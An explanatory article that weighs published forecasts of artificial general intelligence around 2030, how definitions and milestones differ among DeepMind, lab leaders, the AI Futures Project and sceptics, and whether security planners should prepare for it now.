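# Predictions of artificial general intelligence by 2030 and whether security planning should rely on them

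## The disagreement among security experts and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. Several laboratories and forecasters now publish timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI or some other stated level of ability will arrive, and a number of these fall around 2030. People who protect computer networks, hospitals or power grids have to decide whether to start planning for AGI now or wait until it is closer.

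Security experts disagreed about this in public at RSAC Conference 2025, an annual event in San Francisco that drew more than 44,000 attendees that year (ITPro, *RSAC Conference 2025 live*, 2025). On the second day, 29 April, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft hosted a keynote panel with John "Four" Flynn, who runs security and privacy at Google DeepMind; Daniel Rohrer, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia who is responsible for the security of its software products; and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government team that studies how AI might affect national security.

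The panel disagreed about how much security professionals need to consider AGI now, according to ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort* (2025). Flynn had co-authored a DeepMind paper that treats 2030 as a plausible date. Rohrer argued that the date matters less than having the right framework to assess AGI when it comes. Such a framework is a standing set of tests, thresholds and responsibilities for judging new systems. Rohrer worried about a gap opening between the ability to measure what these systems can do and the ability to control them. If the two kept pace, Rohrer was "pretty comfortable about any timeline".

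ITPro reported Rohrer's argument but no reply from Flynn. It also reported Leung's view that testing for dangerous abilities needs far more effort, but not Leung's position on AGI. ITPro's *RSAC Conference day two*, a second account of the same session, doesn't mention AGI, so the word "divided" is one reporter's summary.

Four weeks before the conference, Flynn co-signed a DeepMind post, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which called for planning and preparation before AGI arrives. About a year into the DeepMind job, Flynn told SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that AGI is coming, and that yesterday's threats (state hacking, extortion, theft of intellectual property) are still here and will continue. Flynn therefore seems unlikely to give up present defence for the sake of a forecast. The difference on stage may have been one of emphasis, but where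 to put money and staff remains a real question.

### What counts as AGI

To interpret a forecast of AGI by 2030, readers need to know what the forecaster expects to happen by then. Three definitions of AGI are common, and some are harder to meet than others.

The first definition concerns paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system must do the work better than people and largely on its own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the US research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human authors revised. It uses a less demanding definition, under which a system qualifies if it performs most such work at or above human level, and it emphasises measurable performance rather than autonomy. Neither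 definition specifies which tasks count or how many make up "most".

Surveys of AI researchers often define the threshold by professions instead, as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Researchers call this high-level machine intelligence, but they use the label inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues give it this meaning in one chapter, but in their summary they use it for machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a much harder threshold to meet.

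The paper that Flynn co-authored uses Google DeepMind's definition of AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. In programming, for example, the system would have to match the top 1% of people who already have that skill, and it would have to perform similarly in many other fields. This threshold is the "exceptional" level on an earlier DeepMind scale called Levels of AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the scale as placing a "competent" system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one at the 90th and an "exceptional" one at the 99th.

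DeepMind sometimes sets a lower bar for AGI. The post by Dragan and colleagues introducing the paper describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Flynn co-wrote both the post and the paper. A security manager who read only the post would picture a much less capable system than one who read the paper, and would reasonably expect it sooner.

Researchers have also tried to turn the definition into a measurement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent across ten areas of cognition, using a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Burnell and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, also propose ten faculties, including reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would compare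 a system's scores with the range found in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They want a profile instead of a single total because a system with one serious weakness will probably fail at some things that most people can do.

Whether AGI is still in the future now depends on how it is defined. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and Rohrer's boss, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. When Huang made a similar claim earlier in the year, his test was whether an AI agent could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building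 Nvidia at zero. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still placed AGI up to four years away, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). These executives may disagree more about the definition of AGI than about what AI systems can do.

The definition of AGI matters for planning. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is 69 years later. The report also describes 2024 exercises in which participants role-played a government response to AGI. Their recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

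A general-purpose model can be used for many kinds of task, and today's leading models are all general-purpose whether or not anyone calls them AGI. Rohrer said on the panel that a model may be built to do 3,000 things, but the system around it can restrict it to the one a company needs. Security teams already deal with general-purpose models every day, but they disagree about whether to plan for models whose abilities reach the levels described above.

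### Three dates that forecasts run together

Even with an agreed definition, "AGI by 2030" could refer to any of three events that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of widely used products and working routines. The third is when society measurably changes, whether in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

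Decades can pass between a technology's arrival and its broad economic effects. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. The delay may be shorter for AI because software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But the two dates are still separate, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

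Security planners usually care most about the first date. A new technology changes the labour market only after thousands of firms have bought it and reorganised around it, so a labour ministry can watch the change and adjust. An attacker needs only one working copy, and might rent access to it, steal it from the developer or, in the case of a state, build it. The damage can therefore come long before the technology has changed most workplaces. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to developments in capability and let education and employment policy follow the economic evidence. They add that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition.

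Waiting to see what attackers do is a poor substitute, because defenders see only part of it. At the conference, Flynn suggested that the most serious adversaries probably do their heavy AI work on their own machines, using customised or freely downloadable models. If so, AI companies' misuse records would not include this work, because they cover only the companies' own services.

The first date poses problems of its own, though. Outsiders may not learn of it, since a company can keep a new model to itself for months. Tests may not settle it either. A capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do and especially whether it can do something dangerous, measures performance on particular tasks and may be a poor guide to broad ability in the real world. And a capability that exists only inside a well-guarded laboratory does not threaten a hospital in Leeds until someone gains access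 to it or the system itself causes harm. A planner therefore also needs an estimate of the time between the capability's arrival and the threat, which published AGI forecasts seldom provide.

### What present defence covers

Present defence means protecting systems against the kinds of attack that already happen. Its core is patching, or installing fixes for known flaws before attackers exploit them. It also includes access control, which limits how many systems a stolen password can reach, and the detection of intruders who get in anyway. Recovery means restoring systems and data after an attack succeeds. Governments add national contingency plans, which set out who does what if an attack cuts off power, payments or medical care.

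These activities run over very different periods. An organisation can install an urgent patch within days, but new tools and staff usually have to wait for a budget. On the same day as the panel, Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence advised organisations to look at what AI could do for their security over the next six to twelve months. Replacing old equipment or an encryption system can take years. A contingency plan has no fixed end date, because governments write it for an event that may come next week or never. Sarma and colleagues use contingency planning as their model for AGI, noting that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

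Lead time, the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it in place, is what matters when comparing these periods with a forecast. When Flynn and Rohrer spoke, the start of 2030 was less than five years away, and in December 2026 it is about three. A team that can patch in a week gains nothing by reserving that week now, but an operator that needs six years to replace the control systems in its power stations would already be late if the 2030 date is right.

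Another panel that day, on cryptography, discussed a case in which security experts do act early on a distant threat. ITPro reported that the speakers thought quantum computers were probably more than a decade from being able to break current encryption, yet wanted organisations to begin protecting their data at once. Attackers can copy encrypted files today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them, so information that must stay secret for decades is already exposed. The mathematician Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT recommended adding a newer, quantum-resistant method on top of existing encryption. The case is a useful but limited comparison for AGI. Cryptographers know fairly exactly what a quantum computer would break and have a replacement ready, whereas nobody has a comparable list of what AGI would break.

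### The three positions

Some experts would plan for general capabilities now, because the consequences could be severe and some defences take years to build. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk by four RAND researchers, presents a milder form of this view. It describes AGI as plausible and something the US national security community should take seriously, but its pace as highly uncertain.

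Others, including Rohrer, think the date matters less than being able to assess AGI systems when they arrive and keep them under control.

A third group would base defence on existing threats, because attackers still succeed by ordinary means and the remedies are known. Kevin Mandia, the former head of the security firm Mandiant, came close to this position at the same conference. According to ITPro's *RSAC Conference 2025 was a sobering reminder of the challenges* (2025), he said that many breaches are preventable, first of all by prompt patching, and that identity management and AI would grow in importance. He was not responding to Flynn or Rohrer, and the article includes no comment from him on AGI.

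## Published predictions that put AGI around 2030

In the April 2025 DeepMind paper that Flynn co-authored, Shah and colleagues write that they are "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI systems will arrive, but that "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030". They give no probability. For the forecast to come true, a system would have to meet the paper's 99th-percentile standard, which also covers learning new skills, by then. Nolan's news article quotes the hedged sentence, but its headline, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, turns "plausible" into a prediction.

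That standard doesn't define who counts as skilled. Albanie, a co-author of the paper, told Filan (2025), in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, that skilled jugglers might be people who can keep three balls in the air, but conceded that somebody still has to decide who has the skill.

### Why DeepMind considers 2030 plausible

One of Shah and colleagues' arguments is that growth in computing power and data, along with better algorithms, has driven most AI progress so far, can plausibly continue at its recent pace for five years, and will probably keep making systems more capable. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, whereas mobile phone use, at its fastest, doubled each year. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If both trends held for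 five years, the largest training run would use about a thousand times more computing power, and reaching a given level of performance would take about 1/180 of the computing power it takes now.

To check whether such growth is physically possible, the paper relies on a 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch examined whether a developer could carry out a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. It found that electricity, chips, training data and the minimum time a signal needs to pass through a very large network would not prevent a run of that size. Developers could probably find sites supplying one to five gigawatts, and chips equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch thought they might also spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, because wages make up more than half of world economic output and a company that could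 automate much of the work behind them would earn a great deal.

The paper uses 2030 partly for convenience. Albanie told Filan that 2030 is "a cute date", partly because the Epoch study looked that far ahead. The paper also explains that five years is as far ahead as its authors can make reasonably informed estimates. It contains no calculation that singles out 2030 as the year of AGI.

The Epoch study also does not show that 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power would be enough for AGI. For that question, Shah and colleagues cite other people's forecasts, which vary widely. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median date for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution at around 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030. Tom Davidson, another researcher, put the median for the same event at 2043. In separate work based only on the history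 of comparable technologies, not on how AI is built, he gave AGI an 8 percent chance by 2036. Shah and colleagues conclude that a broad range of dates, including 2030, is plausible. That is reason enough for an AI developer to prepare safeguards, but it does little to help an outsider judge how likely AGI is by 2030.

### The paper's other assumptions

Shah and colleagues assume that developers will keep using the current approach, in which systems learn from data and search for answers with ever more computing power. They define the approach loosely. Albanie said it would still include systems that abandon the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but not copying human brains into computers. If progress under the current approach stalled, the paper's safety plan would become much less relevant, but so would the dangers it addresses. Shah and colleagues say they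 would have to fundamentally rethink the plan if a different approach took over.

They also assume that AI won't stop improving once it matches people, and they looked for a principled reason why its abilities should stop there but didn't find one. In chess, the best programs already have a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, so a program would be expected to score almost 99 percent against the strongest player in history.

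A further assumption matters more for the date, because much of the argument since 2025 has turned on it. Shah and colleagues think AI could plausibly speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research again. They borrow a model from economics:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort and θ is a constant. λ describes how much additional effort helps, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, so I can be replaced with a multiple of A. Progress then keeps accelerating if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, while the feedback loop weakens if r is below 1.

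The evidence on r is mixed. The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the central estimate was above 1, but the data were too thin to rule out a lower value. The model leaves out AI researchers' need for chips to run experiments, so it overestimates speed. On the other hand, it holds the number of chips fixed, although companies are buying more.

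Finally, the paper assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that abilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort increase. This would let developers test safeguards on one generation of systems before the next arrives. However, progress could be continuous and still very fast. If AI took over the research, work that now takes years could be done in months.

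### Whether AGI is too vague to assess

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that AGI is too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", as Nolan reported. A Google spokesperson replied that the paper's approach works with more than one definition and that a strict definition isn't central to its argument.

This reply is a good defence of the safeguards, because a laboratory can test whether a model helps someone break into a power company without first deciding whether the model is AGI. Shah and colleagues similarly write that different harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level can mark where the danger starts. The reply is a weak defence of the date, though. People can judge the 2030 forecast only if they can agree in 2030 on whether AGI has arrived, and the definition doesn't settle which tasks count or who is skilled at them.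 Khlaaf's objection therefore applies more to the forecast than to the safety plan.

### What the laboratory leaders predict

Between January and October 2026, Demis Hassabis moved the latest date in his range for AGI from 2036 to 2029. He had told NBC News in March 2025 that AGI would probably take five to ten years, according to Nolan. He gave the same range at Davos in January 2026, and *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes the exchange. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. By October he was saying two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

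His definition is one of the hardest to meet. At Davos he said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, and be able to produce a new theory of physics or invent a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence and said that robotics was still "way off". By October, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), his standard was the full range of human cognition. Hassabis has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The article doesn't mention physical skill. If Hassabis has dropped that requirement, part of the change in his date comes from a narrower definition.

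Hassabis told Axios that his confidence is growing because AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, suggest that the industry has found the right path. In April 2026 he said that models still needed to learn continuously from experience, remember more reliably, reason without basic mistakes and perform more consistently. He also told Axios that some of his language was deliberately provocative, because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was explaining the phrase "foothills of the singularity" and not his date, but he is trying to persuade as well as to predict.

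Shane Legg, who also signed the paper, has for decades given 2028 as his median, according to Nolan. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI, but in January 2025 he predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028 at the latest. In *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared DeepMind's 2030 with Anthropic's expectation of very powerful systems by the end of 2026, which is now weeks away, or early 2027.

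Sam Altman of OpenAI has been less specific about AGI. He has written that the company is confident it knows how to build AGI, and in October 2025 he set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that he added that OpenAI might fail completely. A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since companies set goals partly to motivate people.

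### The AI Futures Project and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes more detailed forecasts than the laboratories do and revises them every few months. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described AI surpassing human intelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo considered that the most likely year, but his median, the date with equal chances on either side, had already slipped to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time.

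In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model. According to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, mainly because the forecasters now expect AI to help less with AI research before that point. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

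Many reports then exaggerated the change. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that major newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median. As late as October 2026, Voss (2026) still mistakenly reported, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 date was the model's forecast for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's forecasts had been getting earlier again since the spring.

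In April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the change. One was that the group now thought AI models' time horizon was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Another was that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would have to handle reliably from three years to one. In August the group's dates moved slightly earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo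 and Halstead, 2026) said that better evidence had made the group somewhat more confident.

The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The December 2025 model had lowered the estimate of this effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

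All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone comes before AGI in most senses of the term, because a system could excel at AI research and still be poor at other work. The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is an AI that can automate all white-collar work. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, quotes the group's members as giving that a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

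Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. Cotra, whose median forecast in 2022 was 2040, now works at METR. She says that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also calls for far more and better data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says the report didn't surprise him because it matched what the laboratories had already said. He puts the chance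 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent and thinks some people are overreacting.

### Crowd forecasts and the survey of researchers

Sarma and colleagues report that AGI estimates on the public forecasting site Metaculus have also shortened, from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025. This applies to both weaker and stronger versions of AGI, even where the question requires robotics.

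Metaculus also has a question about a demanding version of the Turing test. Three judges each interview an AI and three people for two hours apiece, and the AI passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human. The community put the chance of an AI passing by 2029 at 26 percent in May 2020, according to Shah and colleagues, and at 80 percent by October 2024. Passing would show that a machine can hold a long, convincing conversation, but not that it is in the top 1 percent of programmers or lawyers.

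AI researchers as a group have given much later dates. In the 2023 survey, their median date for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median for the same question was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Although the 2023 survey was published in 2025, the researchers answered it before any of the models that persuaded the AI Futures Project existed, so 2047 is a poor guide to what they would say now. The 13-year drop between the last two surveys also shows how quickly their views can change.

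### The case for later dates

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away. When an interviewer asked what was holding AI agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch had contributed to the *AI 2027* forecast and had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. Two months after the interview, Karpathy tried newer coding agents and wrote that they were dramatically changing his profession, according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He had changed his mind about coding agents, previously his main example of slow progress, but Twyman reports no new date for AGI.

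Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has held more firmly to a late date. He argues that systems based on language models can't match people across all domains, because people learn from a few examples and use common sense. In 2026 he wrote that AGI would not come this decade. In November 2025 he had written in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him, but a year later Kokotajlo was forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Marcus's technical argument doesn't depend on Kokotajlo's opinion, but his use of the postponement as evidence looks premature.

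Other researchers share the doubts about current methods. Voss reports that in a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They pointed to diminishing returns from hardware and from high-quality training data. This conflicts with DeepMind's reasoning less than it seems to, because Shah and colleagues count new algorithms as part of the current approach. A researcher could therefore expect scaling alone to fail and still expect AGI by 2030.

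The most recent case for delay is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, which compared forecasts based on time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam found that the systems handled much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts implied, and that the gap was growing. At 80 percent reliability, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicted. Naam argues that the gap arises because test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas much real work is messier. The finding weakens one of the main arguments for the earliest AGI dates, though it doesn't establish a new date.

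### What remains once the definitions match

The table gives the latest figure for each forecaster, with the event that the forecast concerns.

| Forecaster and date of statement | Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind paper, April 2025 | 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Plausible by 2030 | Shah and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Tom's Guide |
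| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 | Free Press Journal |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | thezvi |
| Metaculus, 2025 | The site's own criteria for AGI | About 2030 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Every task done better and more cheaply than by human workers | Median 2047 | Shah and colleagues |
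| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI, not further defined | About 2035 | Twyman |
| Gary Marcus, 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Not this decade | Marcus |

Some of these forecasts differ less than they seem to, because they concern different milestones. The superhuman AI researcher that Kokotajlo's group expects in 2027 could easily come a year or two before a system with every human cognitive ability, so that forecast is compatible with Hassabis's. The 2047 median is for every task, including physical ones that DeepMind leaves out, so one person could accept both 2030 and 2047. Some of the scepticism is about how quickly society would change after AGI. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by HotNews.ro, said that real-world inertia would delay complete social change, which may be true even if a laboratory builds AGI by 2030.

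Some forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Marcus says he shares the definition Hassabis gave at Davos, but he rules out AGI this decade, while Hassabis now expects it in 2028 or 2029. Both have said that current systems lack important abilities, but they disagree about how soon anyone will develop them. The AI Futures Project and thezvi discuss the same milestone and the same METR report, yet their probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

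The dispute between Naam and the AI Futures Project might be easier to settle, because it is about whether faster progress on tests carries over into real work, which can be measured. For now, the two sides are using evidence from largely different companies. Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail, while the METR report that moved the forecasts is about Anthropic.

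## The case for assuming general capabilities in today's security plans

Kokotajlo, Hassabis and Marcus disagree about when AGI will arrive, but those who would assume general capabilities in today's security plans argue that planners don't need an agreed date. Some protections take so long to build that work has to begin before anyone knows the date, and governments already prepare for grave events without agreeing on how likely they are.

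### Some protections take years

In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that its researchers have repeatedly found that governments would need to develop the tools and plans for an AI crisis long before it came. If the power company described earlier begins its six-year replacement of control systems in December 2026, the new systems will go live at the end of 2032 and may then run for a decade or more, so attackers will have the AI of 2032 and later. The engineers have to assume something about that AI. If they design against the attackers of 2026, they are also making a forecast, because they are betting that six more years of AI progress won't matter much. People who favour planning for AGI therefore argue that leaving it out of a plan is not a neutral choice.

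Public bodies can be as slow as power companies. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the legal research group LawAI, notes that the framework isn't due until June 2027 and that the Pentagon doesn't have to assess any of its major AI systems until January 2028. Meanwhile, developers release new frontier models many times a year. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces also take years to turn a new AI system into an advantage in battle. If so, an American lead of three to six months over Chinese models means very little.

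Supporters of this argument don't always mention that starting now makes a difference only if AGI arrives within a certain range of dates. If it arrives in 2028, the power company is too late even if it starts today, except to the extent that a half-finished system helps. If it arrives in 2045, the company could wait until the late 2030s and still finish in time. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge the first case, writing that many of the preparations they recommend would not mature under the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize whatever they can carry out quickly. A planner who believes the earliest forecasts therefore has less reason to start a six-year project for AGI's sake and more reason to spend this winter on backups and emergency plans.

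### Planning without agreed odds

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) base the second argument on history. The attacks of 11 September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Chorev and Predd write that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly didn't plan for the hardest forms they might take, so they had to improvise.

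Chorev and Predd say there is no way of knowing AI's exact trajectory, and despite their essay's title, they don't claim that the worst is likely. They argue that readers, whether bullish or bearish about AI, should be ready to change their strategy if events force them to, possibly within the decade or even the current presidential term. They also expect some preparations that look unnecessary now to seem obvious in hindsight.

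Hindsight also weakens the examples, because Chorev and Predd chose three crises that happened. A list of crises that officials feared but that never came would support a different conclusion. The history is a good reason to plan for surprises, but governments can't use it to decide how much to spend on this one.

Sarma and colleagues' comparison with a crisis over Taiwan holds in that the odds of both are uncertain, but it helps less in deciding what a plan should contain. Military planners know roughly what an invasion fleet looks like and where it would have to land, while nobody knows this much about an AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) concedes this, arguing that AGI's effects are so large and so uncertain that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. It argues that policy will instead develop through crises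 and specific incidents, and that a government can prepare by improving its ability to respond.

At a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described in January, participants disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. Several said that expert forecasts had been getting earlier and that this strengthened the case for early, precautionary planning. They preferred to define advanced AI by what it could do, such as automating much of research and development, working alone for long periods or shaping the outcome of a military conflict.

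Chua Kuan Seah, deputy chief executive of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, has argued publicly for preparing cyber defences for AGI now. In *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, a World Economic Forum article, Kemba Walden of the Paladin Global Institute, Chua and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song define AGI as highly autonomous AI that can perform most cognitive tasks as well as humans. They expect it to run whole campaigns, whereas defenders today mostly deal with single incidents. An attacker might time a data breach to coincide with a disinformation campaign and a disruption of supply chains. Operations that used to take weeks could take hours, and a system could make thousands of inexpensive attempts until one worked.

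They expect defenders to benefit too, since AI might cut patching cycles from months to days. They think the outcome depends on who adopts the technology faster, and that attackers experiment freely while bureaucracy and old procedures hold defenders back. An organisation that waits for AGI before changing its procedures would start at a disadvantage. Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, is more pessimistic about the near term. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, Nevo said that cyberattacks are the most imminent AI risk, though not necessarily the worst, and that there are good reasons to expect the new capabilities to favour attackers at first.

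Walden and colleagues call AGI a moving target and give no date for it. Their argument doesn't require one, because it depends only on the possibility that AGI arrives before defenders have adapted. Much of what they recommend would therefore follow from faster attacks even if the system behind them was not general.

### What officials did in simulated crises

RAND has tried to find out what such plans should contain by placing people in simulated crises. Its AGI centre has run hundreds of these simulations, called "Day After AGI", according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Girven, writing for the centre, describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

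In the format Smith and colleagues describe, ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, meet for two hours without having to prepare. In the exercises that RAND has described in most detail, they play the president's most senior security officials, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They respond to a crisis, receive an update that changes it, respond again and recommend a course of action to the president. Nobody has to decide how likely the crisis is, because in the game it has already begun. The researchers record what the participants tried to find out and which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

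In the scenario called Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, US intelligence first tells participants that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company crosses a threshold that it says amounts to AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Others, who worried more about safety, would have given up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding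 with Beijing.

Participants also had to judge for themselves whether China's timetable and the company's claim were credible, so people who faced the same scenario recommended nearly opposite policies. Agreeing to assume AGI would not have resolved their differences, because they also disagreed about what AGI was, what advantage it would give and how much time was left to act. A plan that assumes AGI also has to state what the system can do, who controls it and how much warning there will be.

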